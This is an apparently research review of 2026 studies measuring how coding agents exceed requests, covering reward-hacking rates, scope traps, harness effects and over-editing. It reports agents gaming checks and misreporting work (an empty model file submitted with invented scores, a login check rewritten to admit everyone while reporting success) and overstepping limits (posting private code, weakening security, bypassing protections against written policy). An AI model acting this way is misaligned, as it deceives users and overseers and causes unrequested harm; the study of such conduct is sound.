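Researchers without access to checkpoints can compare finished models that share the same pretraining. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, tracing a fault through logs and speeding up a program. Each job had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had the same pretraining. According to Thaman, V3's later training focused on imitation, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero did so in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

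The overall gap is much too large to be chance. The two intervals are consistent with about 2 shortcuts by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero in about 275 scored cases. Thaman also reports V3 rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for each of the four task families, and treats the agreement between families as further evidence. But two shortcuts can't produce nonzero rates in all four families. Each family has ten instances with six scored steps each, so even one shortcut would give that family a rate of 1.7%. The agreement between families deserves little weight until someone explains these figures.

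A bigger problem is that the two models differ in two ways. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning, and it skipped the imitation stage in which a model usually learns to carry out requests as people intend them. Either could explain the gap. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason, and adds that the same pattern holds within other companies. Shortcut rates for OpenAI's models range from 0.9% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to 11.8% for o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took shortcuts in 3.9% of cases and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. Thaman explains the difference between the Anthropic models by classing the older one as more reasoning-focused, but it could equally show that a developer's other training can stop a model from taking shortcuts.

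Most of these shortcuts also involve doing less than the user asked, rather than more. In one case R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a small statistical model and evaluate it. It read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never opened the model file, and handed in an empty file with invented scores. Skipping or faking required steps was the most common kind of shortcut, at 31% of the total. Tampering with the evaluation, at 19%, is closer to a side action, because it changes something the user did not ask the agent to touch.

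Both models took shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks, where the typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3% and V3's to 3.9%. If reinforcement learning strengthens a tendency to save effort, it should make optional tidying rarer. A high shortcut rate on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model will also add unrequested features or rewrite working code.

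Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, measured surplus work directly. This was mainly unrequested checks, such as rerunning a test that had just passed or running a project's whole test suite when the request concerned one file. When the request left the amount of checking open, the small model Qwen3.5-4B did surplus work in 70.3% of attempts. Four leading models ranged from 64.0%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, to 97.9%, for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with no obvious trend from the small model to the large ones. Because the models differ in size, data and much else, the figures cannot show what outcome training contributed, but they give no sign of a steep rise like the one in Thaman's results.

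### How far the evidence supports each cause

Luo and colleagues come close to testing whether extra actions help attempts pass. Over a whole training run of the small model, attempts with unneeded checks passed 97.8% of the time, and attempts without them passed 96.5% of the time. By Reflection's equation, that is an advantage of about 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.52 in the invented group of 16 attempts at the date parser, so an outcome reward would barely change how often the model makes such checks.

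The tasks were very easy, though. Typical ones were to run a named test and report the result, or to add an entry to a list and run the matching test. When nearly every attempt is already right, another check rarely finds an error. In a difficult repair, running the full test suite can reveal a broken feature while there is still time to fix it. Du and colleagues trained on harder problems, keeping only those that a separate model solved one to three times in four tries, and rereading edited files became almost universal. Together, the two studies give moderate support to the idea that outcome rewards encourage extra checking where it is useful, but neither shows that they encourage extra code.

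The growth in rereading is equally consistent with unrequested extras merely accompanying careful work. Counting purely cosmetic edits would test this, but none of these studies did so. The patches from the start and end of Du and colleagues' training run would be a good place to look.

There is little evidence on whether agents overstep because asking or stopping earns nothing. The promise experiment is the most relevant, since the model there can either admit that it is stuck or exceed a limit it has accepted. The late checkpoint mostly exceeded the limit when it believed that only completion was rewarded, and mostly kept to it when it believed that honesty was rewarded. This is what one would expect if agents overstep partly because stopping is unrewarded. But the researchers changed only what the model believed about the reward, not how it had been trained. None of these studies compared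 training with and without a simulated user who answers questions.

The last possibility is that the habit existed before training and training did not change it. The model that Du and colleagues started with already reread edited files in nearly three quarters of its attempts, so their training strengthened an existing habit. Luo and colleagues trained their small model with 12 rounds of reinforcement learning, and its rate of excessive checking on open requests went from 59.4% to 64.6%, a change within the range of chance. The habit looks like it persisted, but they rewarded only attempts that passed without any excess, so the run does not show what rewarding passing alone would do. The penalty for excess provided little training signal, because in 71% of the groups of attempts at open requests every attempt earned the same reward.

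Neither result shows where the tendency to do more than asked came from. Both teams started from finished models that developers had already trained to follow instructions and use tools, probably with some reinforcement learning. Separating the effects of imitation training from those of the earlier reinforcement learning would require weights saved between the two stages, which developers seldom release.

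## Controlled scenarios that test whether agents stay within a request

Researchers without access to checkpoints can still put a finished agent in a constructed scenario and count how often it oversteps. These experiments measure side actions directly, unlike most comparisons of models. They cannot isolate the effect of outcome rewards, because every finished model went through several kinds of training. But a researcher can keep the same weights and change the request or the harness. If the rate of overreach then changes a lot, training is not the only cause.

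### How a trap works

Qu and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios around ordinary requests, such as tidying a folder or repairing a test, and varied them automatically to get 500. They ran these on 15 combinations of model and harness, for about 7,500 runs. Each scenario contains at least one trap, which is an out-of-scope action paired with a fixed rule for detecting it, such as checking whether a particular file has disappeared. A run counts as overeager if any rule detects an out-of-scope action. The researchers don't use a language model to judge runs. To apply the rules, they log the agent's shell commands and its use of built-in file tools, and compare snapshots of the files from before and after the run.

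A trap is informative only if a careful agent can avoid it. The researchers therefore scripted three imaginary agents for each scenario (cautious, moderate and overeager) and worked out the set T of traps that each would set off. They accepted a scenario only if

*T(cautious) ⊆ T(moderate) ⊆ T(overeager), with T(cautious) ≠ T(overeager)*

In a scenario about clearing out an unfamiliar directory, the cautious script deletes only temporary files and sets off no traps. The moderate script also deletes an old database script, which sets off one trap, and the overeager script deletes two whole folders, which sets off both traps. This check filtered out very little, since only five of 505 candidates were rejected, and those were duplicates of other scenarios.

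Two people then reviewed 50 runs, 25 of which the rules had flagged as overeager. The reviewers agreed with 19 of the flags and found no overeager runs among the other 25. The false alarms came from one type of scenario, in which files change between a check and an action, because a faulty rule could fire on an empty snapshot. In one repetition with the model GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, that type accounted for 11 of the 62 flags, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high.

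Most of the behavior the benchmark flagged involved risky actions rather than extra code. Agents often weakened security checks, exposed personal data or changed configuration files. In the 25 scenarios labelled "scope creep", no runs were flagged in three of the four harnesses, and 9.3% were flagged in the fourth. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about rewritten helper functions or added features.

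In one of its cases, the user reported that a test of an admin page was failing with the message "unauthorized" and asked the agent to make it pass. The existing login check refused everyone. The agent, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code, rewrote the check to let everyone in, left a comment where the real check should go, and reported that the test now passed. A training check that ran only that test would have rewarded the change.

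### Requests that state their limits

Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the request for each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a passage stating what the user consented to, and ran both in Claude Code. Removing the passage raised the rate of overreach from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Each increase is unlikely to be due to chance, although 17.1% of 76 is only 13 runs.

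In these scenarios, the same models mostly respected a limit when the user wrote it down. Much of the overreach came from how the agents interpreted requests that didn't state one. Qu and colleagues warn that a benchmark that spells out the permitted scope may therefore be testing whether an agent can match its actions to a list rather than whether it can infer what the user meant.

The effect was much smaller in the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varies the style of the prompt, the number of files, the distractions and the choice of traps. There, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated limit and 11.8% of those with an explicit one. This 2.6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

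The gap shrank almost entirely because the rate of overstepping with explicit limits rose from zero to 11.8%. The rate without limits was similar in both experiments. Qu and colleagues explain that they picked the first 76 scenarios by hand and that these were unusually sensitive to wording. Those scenarios also gave unstable results. When they repeated the test with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 6.6% of the requests without limits instead of 21.1%.

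Explicit limits clearly help in some situations, but their average effect is uncertain. The larger set compares about 170 scenarios with an explicit limit to about 170 different ones without one, so differences between the scenarios add noise. A rough 95% interval for the benefit of an explicit limit runs from minus 5 to plus 10 points, so the results don't show that limits are useless.

Lim and Neo found a stronger effect in a narrower setting, where a technical protection blocked the agent's task. Without a written policy, all three models they tested usually worked around the protection. When a sentence in the project's instructions prohibited this, two of the models stopped completely, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 still did it in 13 of 100 sessions.

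### The same model in different harnesses

Qu and colleagues also ran three models in four harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent triggered at least one trap.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
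| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6's overeager rate ranges from 1.1% to 27.7% across harnesses, with the same weights. It is the most overeager of the three models in Claude Code and the least overeager in Codex CLI, so model rankings from one harness may not hold in another. Agents in OpenHands completed 74.8% of their tasks, slightly more than in the other harnesses, so their low overeager rates do not come from doing less work.

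The 27.7% figure is probably based on fewer runs than the 500 the paper reports. The detailed results for that combination list 14 critical violations but imply that 8.8% of runs contained at least one, which is possible only if there were at most about 160 runs. Even with 160 runs, the gap between Claude Code and OpenHands would be far too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear which part of the harness makes the difference. Qu and colleagues credit OpenHands' practice of asking the user before it continues. But they switched off interactive confirmation in OpenHands, Claude Code and Codex CLI for the experiment, so formal approval requests cannot be the explanation. The cause might be the standing instructions, the tools or the way the harness hands control back to the user, but nobody tested these separately.

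OpenHands looks much worse in another benchmark. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,400 tasks built from 115 real projects and tests three models in OpenHands and two other open-source harnesses, smolagents and Agno. In some tasks, the user only wanted the agent to run or test an existing function. Gemini 2.5 Flash made unnecessary changes to the environment, such as installing packages, in 11% of these runs in smolagents and 53% in OpenHands. It failed about half the tasks in both, so the amount of work it did doesn't simply explain the difference. In Agno the rate was 5%, but the model failed nearly every task there.

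The model Qwen3-Coder left unrequested files behind in 5.5% of such runs in smolagents and 78% in OpenHands. This contrast is harder to interpret because Qwen3-Coder failed twice as many tasks in smolagents, which would have given it fewer occasions to create files. Many of the files were also draft or test scripts, and Lim and Neo count a scratch file in a sensible place as acceptable initiative. A leftover script may annoy a user, but it is much less serious than a disabled login check.

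According to Do and colleagues, OpenHands made unwanted changes because its file tool combines reading with writing, which lets an agent edit files even when the task is only to look at them. That would explain why OpenHands did badly on these tasks but well on Qu and colleagues' traps. A harness can make one kind of side action easy and another rare, so describing it as generally cautious or permissive hides the difference.

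The model mattered more when the task was to write the body of a function. Agents changed other existing files in at most 3.2% of runs, but they often altered the function's written description. GPT-5 did so in 50.5% of runs in smolagents and 59.3% in OpenHands, compared with 13.8% and 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model's editing habits seem to have persisted across harnesses. This is consistent with habits learned in training, although the results do not show which stage of training would have produced them.

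### Overreach in everyday tasks

A large harness effect does not appear everywhere. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Only 32 of the tasks concern software, while others involve travel, shopping, finance, health records and office work.

Each task has what the researchers call an authorization contract, which lists the user's instruction, the conditions for finishing the job and the specific actions that would exceed the instruction. In one case, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix, so a benchmark that scored only the fix would record a success. But the agent also posts private code in a reply from the user's account.

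Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, produced 6,864 runs. Agents did something on the forbidden list in 19.2% of them. This figure excludes any overreach not on the list. It also covers 118 tasks with planted instructions or forged approvals, which this report treats as attacks rather than side actions. But the attacks do not seem to have inflated the figure. On 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with a malicious trigger and 23.5% of runs with an ordinary one, such as a vague instruction or a tempting item next to the one the user meant.

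The average rate varied little between the three harnesses, from 18.1% to 19.7%, and more between models, from 15.4% to 23.7%. The harnesses included OpenHands and a version of Claude Code's software, so the wide gap that Qu and colleagues found between those two products was nearly absent here.

The most likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues gave every harness the same task-specific tools, such as those for sending mail or making bookings, while each harness kept its own standing instructions and way of running the agent. If a harness influences agents mainly through its tools, giving every harness the same tools would remove most of the difference. But the two experiments also used different models and kinds of task, so a direct test of this explanation would need to change the tools and the instructions separately. Even in this experiment, the harness mattered for some models. OpenAI's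 GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overstepped in 13.5% of runs in one harness and 18.9% in another.

The experiment also offers some evidence against the idea that agents overreach mainly because they fail to work out what the user meant. If they did, more reasoning should help, but the rate of overreach was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The combinations of model and harness that completed more tasks did not overstep any less either. The extra reasoning may have gone into finishing the task rather than considering its limits, but these results give no sign that greater general ability reduces overreach.

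Agents could put questions to a simulated user at any point in a run. They overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted this user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, effort and subject area. Part of it results from the study's design, because the simulated user refuses any forbidden action that the agent proposes. Agents may also be more cautious in some runs, which would lead them both to ask more questions and to overstep less.

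Models differed greatly in how often they consulted the user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 45.6% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%. Combinations of model and harness that asked more tended to overstep less (correlation −0.57). This would be expected if training that gives no credit for questions led agents to guess what they were allowed to do. But nobody outside the developers knows how much either model's training rewarded questions, so these results cannot confirm that explanation.

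### Edits in reply to questions

A capable model may recognise an invented scenario as a test and behave differently, which could affect all these rates. Lim and Neo reduced this risk by taking 100 real, public sessions between programmers and Claude Code, cutting each one partway through, and letting another model continue as the agent. A further model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, played the user and supplied the results of the agent's commands for up to three more exchanges. Testing three models in three situations produced 900 continuations.

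The method seems to have kept the sessions realistic. A judge compared transcripts with other real sessions and picked the transcript as more realistic 42% of the time for continuations, 43% for original sessions, and 29% for scenarios that a model invented from scratch. The agent did not say outright in any of the 900 continuations that it was in a test.

In one of the three situations, the user only asked questions and never requested a change. Some questions were about method, such as how to deploy the program, and others implied a weakness, such as why a function was slow or whether there was a better way to write it. The standing instructions told the agent to make the smallest change that would accomplish the request. Kimi K3 changed something anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

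When asked whether something was feasible, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." In a Kimi K3 session, the user asked why the agent had chosen a silent fallback over stopping the run, and whether that would create a duplicate task. The agent agreed with both criticisms and edited three files, adding a change the user had not mentioned. In another session, Kimi K3 reasoned that the user's message was a question but "might be inviting a solution", then edited the file without checking whether the user wanted an edit.

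These counts come from a language model judge. A human reviewer read ten of the question-only sessions without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on seven. After weighting the sample to match all 300 sessions, Lim and Neo estimated the judge's precision at 0.55, meaning the reviewer would have upheld only 55% of its positive verdicts. Its recall was 1.00, so it missed nothing the reviewer would have flagged.

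In all three disagreements, the agent had edited only comments, a Markdown document or a file of background notes, and the reviewer had not counted this as acting. Lim and Neo kept the judge's verdicts because their definition covers any edit to a file. That is reasonable for measuring overreach, since a user who asks a question has not requested new comments either. For how often agents changed working code, the check suggests a figure closer to half the published counts, or about 29 of the 52 sessions across the three models. With only ten sessions checked, the true share could be much higher or lower, and it could differ between models.

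The sessions may have encouraged the edits. Lim and Neo chose sessions in which the agent had written all the code, so it had already been responding to the user's messages by changing code. A model continuing such a session might reasonably take "is there a better way to do this?" as a polite request for a change, and some users would mean it as one. Asking the same questions at the start of a new session would show how much the history contributes, but the researchers did not try this.

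However, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra continued the same 100 sessions with the same standing instructions and tools, and one acted five times as often as the other. That difference has to come from the models, not the history. Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, suspects that training on long tasks made the model excessively proactive.

### Eagerness to please the user

An agent that fixes code in reply to a criticism could be trying to please the critic. Language models tend to agree with users and back down when challenged, which researchers call sycophancy. The usual explanation is a different kind of training from outcome-based training, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce the ones they like. Raters may reward agreement even when it is unhelpful. If sycophancy causes overreach, outcome rewards may have little to do with it.

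Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, tested how far coding agents will go along with a pointless request. They used 60 Java programs that were already in good order: 50 short solutions to standard problems and 10 highly graded student projects. A simulated developer asked the agent to refactor the program (improve its structure without changing what it does), then asked for further refactoring nine times. The developer never named a file, a fault or a reason.

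Five models ran in Codex or Claude Code for a total of 3,000 turns, and the agent left the code alone in only 454 of them. Standard measures of code quality improved sharply after the first turn and barely at all afterwards, so most of the later editing achieved little. On the short programs, before agents first declined to edit, they changed an amount of code that ranged from about 8 times the original length for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31 times for GPT-5.4.

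Claude Opus 4.8 first left the short programs unchanged after about three turns on average, sooner than any other model. When the developer kept asking, it resumed editing and made further changes equivalent to 6.7 times the original code. In a smaller follow-up test, neither higher reasoning effort nor replacing the vague requests with specific ones in the style of an experienced programmer stopped the editing.

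Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often made edits in the same turn in which they said no change was needed, in up to 71.7% of such turns for Opus 4.8 on the student projects. This result is less reliable because the researchers counted the same kind of turn in two different ways. They used a keyword search to find turns in which an agent said it was done. When they measured the search's accuracy, they counted a flagged turn with an edit as a search error, but when they calculated the 71.7%, they counted it as the agent contradicting itself. Someone would have to read those turns to determine how many are search errors and how many are contradictions.

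The experiment shows that these agents are bad at refusing work that no longer helps. It is weaker evidence about unrequested work, because the developer asked for every round of edits. Jiang and colleagues chose this user as a demanding worst case, and an agent that obeys such a user is staying within the literal request. An agent that tries to please the user could even overreach less when the user has made clear that extra changes are unwelcome.

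The experiment also does not show that ratings from people produced the behaviour, because it did not compare models before and after any kind of training. Outcome rewards could lead to the same result. On tasks built like those of SWE-bench, an attempt that changes nothing always fails, so a model is never rewarded for concluding that the code is fine. It might then keep editing a program that has no bugs, or answer a question with a patch, whether or not it has learned to please people.

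The two explanations make different predictions. If agents edit to please the user, they should edit more often after a criticism than after a neutral question about method. If they have learned that finishing a job means changing code, they should edit almost as often after a neutral question as after a criticism. Lim and Neo's sessions contain both kinds of question, so counting the edits after each would be an easy first test.

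### What training could still explain

Training alone cannot explain overreach, because an agent with the same weights can behave very differently when only the harness or the wording of the request changes. A user who sees an agent overstep therefore cannot conclude that its training caused this, and a developer may be able to reduce the problem without retraining the model.

But training could still determine what a model does when nothing else settles the question. Kimi K3 differed from the other models on identical sessions, so something in how developers made these models must have set how they read an unclear request by default and how much weight they give a stated limit. Outcome rewards are one candidate, but the models also differ in their pretraining text, the examples they imitated and the human ratings they learned from, and none of these experiments separates those influences.

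A strong harness effect is also compatible with a habit that comes from training, because a model can learn to behave differently with different sets of tools. Du and colleagues saw a version of this when training lengthened attempts far more in OpenHands than in Claude Code. The harness results do rule out a fixed tendency to overreach at the same rate in every harness.

Separating the effects of training and the harness would require an experiment that varies both. A researcher could train copies of one model with the same outcome reward, each in a different harness, then test every copy and the untrained original in all the harnesses. The copies would behave like the original if overreach depended only on the harness used in the test, but they would overstep more if training had created the habit, perhaps most of all in the harness where they had trained. The experiment could start with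 the models that Du and colleagues trained in three harnesses.

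## What finished patches show about unneeded code

Finished patches are better evidence about unneeded code than experiments with traps, which mostly detect risky actions. A patch shows every changed line, so a researcher can compare each one with a known minimal fix, or remove it and rerun the tests.

### Repairs with a known minimal fix

Zhu and colleagues made 400 repair tasks by putting one or two small faults, such as `<` in place of `<=`, into working Python functions that averaged about ten lines. They kept a damaged function only if it failed its tests. Each task therefore has a known minimal fix, which is to undo the damage. This fix never touches more than two lines, and in half the tasks it changes a single token (here, one name, number, operator or punctuation mark).

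Their measure, excess edit distance, compares the size of a model's repair with the size of this fix. Let C be the damaged function, G the minimal fix and M the model's repair. The distance d between two versions is the smallest number of tokens that would have to change to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Then:

*excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)*

Suppose a function has 100 tokens and one is wrong. The minimal fix has a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. If a model corrects the token and also adds 25 tokens of input checks, it makes 26 changes and the function grows to 125 tokens. The distance is then 26/125, or 0.208, and the excess over the minimal fix is about 0.20. The measure excludes comments, formatting and repairs that fail the tests. When three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of repairs, the measure matched the majority's judgment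 of which was easier to review in 95% of the decided cases.

The average excess across 50 model settings (each a model with reasoning switched on or off) was 0.195, close to the invented example. Individual repairs could be far larger. One function had an off-by-one error that changing one line would fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which validated the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version pass the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues gave this function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, each model's median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

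Over all 400 tasks, the average excess ranged from 0.060 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.438 for GPT-5. Opus 4.6 also repaired more of the functions, 91% against 71% for GPT-5. The results for the 50 settings give a correlation of about −0.87 between pass rate and excess, so models that repaired more functions tended to have a lower excess. GPT-5.5 was one exception, passing 82% of the tasks with an excess of 0.30. Neither more reasoning nor a larger model reliably made edits smaller. In one family of open models, the version with 32 billion parameters had a higher excess than the one with 14 billion.

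The researchers had GPT-5.5 label the unneeded code in 530 passing repairs from five models, all with an excess of at least 0.5. It found defensive checks or fallbacks in 64.2% of the repairs, rewritten data handling in 63.2%, changed outputs or side effects in 34.7% and added features in 23.6%. A repair could have several labels. One repair for a bug in the timing of a CPU monitor also changed the output file from one record per line to a single list. The tests still passed, but any program that read the old format would probably have failed.

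Those percentages describe only the most excessive 6% of passing repairs. When GPT-5.5 labelled all 8,195 passing repairs, about a quarter had defensive checks and about 12% had added features. GPT-5.5 also wrote 213 of the 530 highly excessive repairs itself. Excluding those 213 lowers the share with defensive checks to 53.0% and raises the share with added features to 30.0%. A human annotator read 100 highly excessive repairs without knowing which model wrote them, and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and four were unclear.

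### The effect of asking for restraint

The standard request in these tests ended with "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131. The excess fell in all 50 settings, and the average pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. Stricter wording had a larger effect. On the small model Qwen3-14B, a limit of three edited lines cut the excess from 0.123 to 0.024 and left the pass rate about the same.

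So models can make smaller repairs than they make by default. Some of the excess may come from the wording of the standard request, since a model could take "complete" as a request to add things. But every model got the same wording, and the differences between models were larger than the effect of adding an instruction to preserve the code. With that instruction, GPT-5 had an excess of 0.228, nearly four times that of Opus 4.6 without it.

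The pass rate rose when the extra code was discouraged. Defensive checks look like precautions, but if the extra code had made passing more likely, the rate should have fallen. On tasks like these, then, an outcome reward would more likely favour small edits than large ones.

That conclusion may not extend to agents working on real projects. Here the fault was always in ten lines of code that the model already had, and the model replied once, without running anything. An agent with a large project and a vague request has more to be unsure about, so extra edits are more likely to help it pass.

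### Reverting one change at a time

Real projects have no known minimal fix. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, therefore tested each change directly. The three researchers, who work at Microsoft, applied this procedure to patches that had already passed their tests:

1. Replay the agent's recorded edits and note which step last wrote each changed line.
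2. Split the final patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, counting a new file as one block.
3. Sort the blocks into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and comments or formatting.
4. Put one block back as it was, leave the rest of the patch in place, and run the task's tests. The block is needed if a test now fails and unneeded if they all pass.
5. Restore the block and repeat with the next one.

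A patch's necessity precision is the share of its blocks that are needed. In the paper's example, a date parser raises an error on an empty string when it should return nothing. An agent fixes the bug, but it also adds a type check and a line of debug logging, and renames a variable. Of these four changes, only the fix makes a test fail when it is removed, so the necessity precision is 1/4.

This measure misses some unneeded edits that excess edit distance would catch. A 60-line rewrite in one unbroken block counts as a single needed change if it contains the fix, because removing the block brings the bug back. A patch with only one block therefore scores 100% automatically. The measure can also undercount needed code. If two blocks each guard against the same error, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both count as unneeded even though the program needs one of them.

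Goel and colleagues graded 7,660 successful attempts by 18 models running in the GitHub Copilot CLI harness. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified, the standard set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, and 932 were on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

### Larger patches, mostly because of tests

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally fixed the problem. That ratio includes the tests that agents wrote but not the developers' own tests, which SWE-bench stores separately. Outside test files the ratio was 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86.

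Goel and colleagues counted every edit to a test file as extra, along with every unneeded block of any other kind. By that count, 61% of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation and 5% comments or formatting. Many users would welcome the tests. When the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, the agents' added tests caught 68.1% of them and the benchmark's own tests caught 77.1%.

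An outcome reward built on SWE-bench's check would give no direct credit for leaving these tests in the patch, because the grader restores the test files before running them. Writing a test could still earn credit indirectly by helping an agent notice a mistake. But models with similar results differ widely in how often they edit test files. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 377 of its analysed patches and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 45 of 367, while their resolve rates were 79.4% and 76.4%. Much of that difference is probably due to something other than the effect of writing tests on passing, such as the examples each model imitated.

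DeepSWE tasks require new features and about six times as many blocks per patch. On these tasks, 58% of the extra edits were code and 26% were tests.

### When agents write the unneeded code

On average, 11% of the code blocks in a SWE-bench Verified patch were unneeded. This average is low partly because more than half of the patches had only one block, which always counts as needed. Across all the patches combined, 3,987 of roughly 15,200 code blocks (26%) were unneeded.

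The researchers tested most of these blocks by running small scripts with and without the block in place. Of those tested, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising or suppressing an error on a nearby input, so a reviewer has to read them.

Leftovers from debugging were rare. A language model labelled the steps in each trajectory, and by its labels, agents wrote only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks while exploring the code, reproducing the bug or testing an idea. They wrote 83% while making the fix and 11% while revising it later. No human checked the labels, though a second model's labels matched 84.4% of them in a sample.

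Writing a fix accounted for 83% of the unneeded code blocks, but also for 86% of all blocks, so it is not especially likely to produce surplus code. About 25% of the blocks from a first fix were unneeded, compared with 29% of those from revisions. Agents rarely leave code behind from experiments, and they write most of the surplus as part of what they present as the solution.

### Why the comparison with developers flips

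Developers also write code that no test requires. Their patches on SWE-bench Verified, graded in the same way, had an average necessity precision of 86.4%, compared with 88.7% for the agents' patches, so by this measure agents leave slightly less unneeded code than developers do.

But the tests miss a lot, because a developer may handle an unusual input correctly without anyone having written a test for it. Goel and colleagues therefore built a stricter check for blocks that had seemed unneeded based on the tests. A language model wrote scripts that call the changed code, and the researchers ran them on three versions of the project: one with the agent's full patch, one with the same patch minus the block, and one with the developer's patch. They counted the block as needed if the developer's version behaved like the full patch, and as unneeded if it behaved like the patch without the block.

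| A block is needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes a task test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% | +2.3 |
| makes a test fail, or loses behaviour that the developer's patch also has | 92.5% | 97.0% | −4.5 |
| makes a test fail, or changes behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% | +0.8 |

The stricter check reclassified 84% of the developers' doubtful blocks as needed, but only 35% of the agents'. Part of this gap arises because the check uses the developer's patch as the standard. A developer's block passes if it does anything, while an agent's block has to do something that the developer also did. When any change of behaviour is enough for both, as in the last row, agents again do slightly better.

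So the answer depends on whether behaviour the developer left out counts as surplus. When judging scope, it arguably should, because the developer's patch is the best available record of the intended change. For 45% of the agents' doubtful blocks, removing the block made the program behave more like the developer's version. Agents therefore seem no more likely than developers to write code that does nothing, but more likely to add behaviour the developer left out. Some of that behaviour may be welcome, because the developer's patch is only one acceptable solution.

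### Removing the surplus afterwards

Goel and colleagues tried three ways of cleaning up patches on SWE-bench Verified without using the task's tests, which an agent would not normally have.

In 3,031 attempts, the agent kept editing after its own tests first passed. Discarding those later edits reduced the number of code blocks by only 2%, because most of the unneeded code was already there when the tests passed.

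A self-audit worked better. The model that wrote each patch, or a closely related model if the original was unavailable, reviewed the finished patch and was asked to justify every change and drop those it could not justify. About 66% of the code blocks the models dropped were unneeded under the stricter check, but they dropped only 36% of all the unneeded blocks. The removals broke 1.8% of the regraded patches.

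Automatic pruning found more of the unneeded code but also did more damage. This method removes each block in turn and leaves it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still pass. It found 67% of the unneeded code in the 2,495 patches where it could run, but fewer than half of the blocks it removed were unneeded. After pruning, almost 11% of the patches no longer passed the task's tests.

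The self-audit suggests that models can recognise some of their surplus code when asked to look for it. Asking for a small patch in advance may help less in whole projects than it did on single functions, since Goel and colleagues cite an experiment in which such prompts had little effect. The results also suggest that training on outcome rewards slightly discourages agents from tidying a patch that already passes, because deleting surplus code can never raise the score and an occasional mistaken deletion lowers it.

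### How often maintainers object to scope

Neither tests nor a developer's patch can show whether a project would want the extra code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. They came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told who had written them. They also reviewed patches by human developers that the projects had accepted.

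The maintainers approved 68% of the human patches, so METR measured the models against that figure instead of 100%. On this scale, the share of tasks with an acceptable patch was 24 points lower than the share that passed the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed.

The review does not report how often maintainers rejected patches because of their scope. Maintainers chose one main reason for each rejection: the patch did not work properly, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. A patch that changed unrelated code counted as breakage only if it broke something. Unneeded code that did no harm would presumably have counted as poor quality, along with bad style and ignored project standards. METR published the share of rejections for each reason only as a chart. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026),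 Simon Ritter of the software company Azul interprets the chart as showing that breakage was rarely the main reason.

The review also left out some common extras, because METR removed stray debugging files from the patches and told maintainers to ignore the usual requirements for tests. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. This fits the tests on small repairs by Zhu and colleagues, where GPT-5 made the largest excess edits, although code quality covers much more than the size of a patch.

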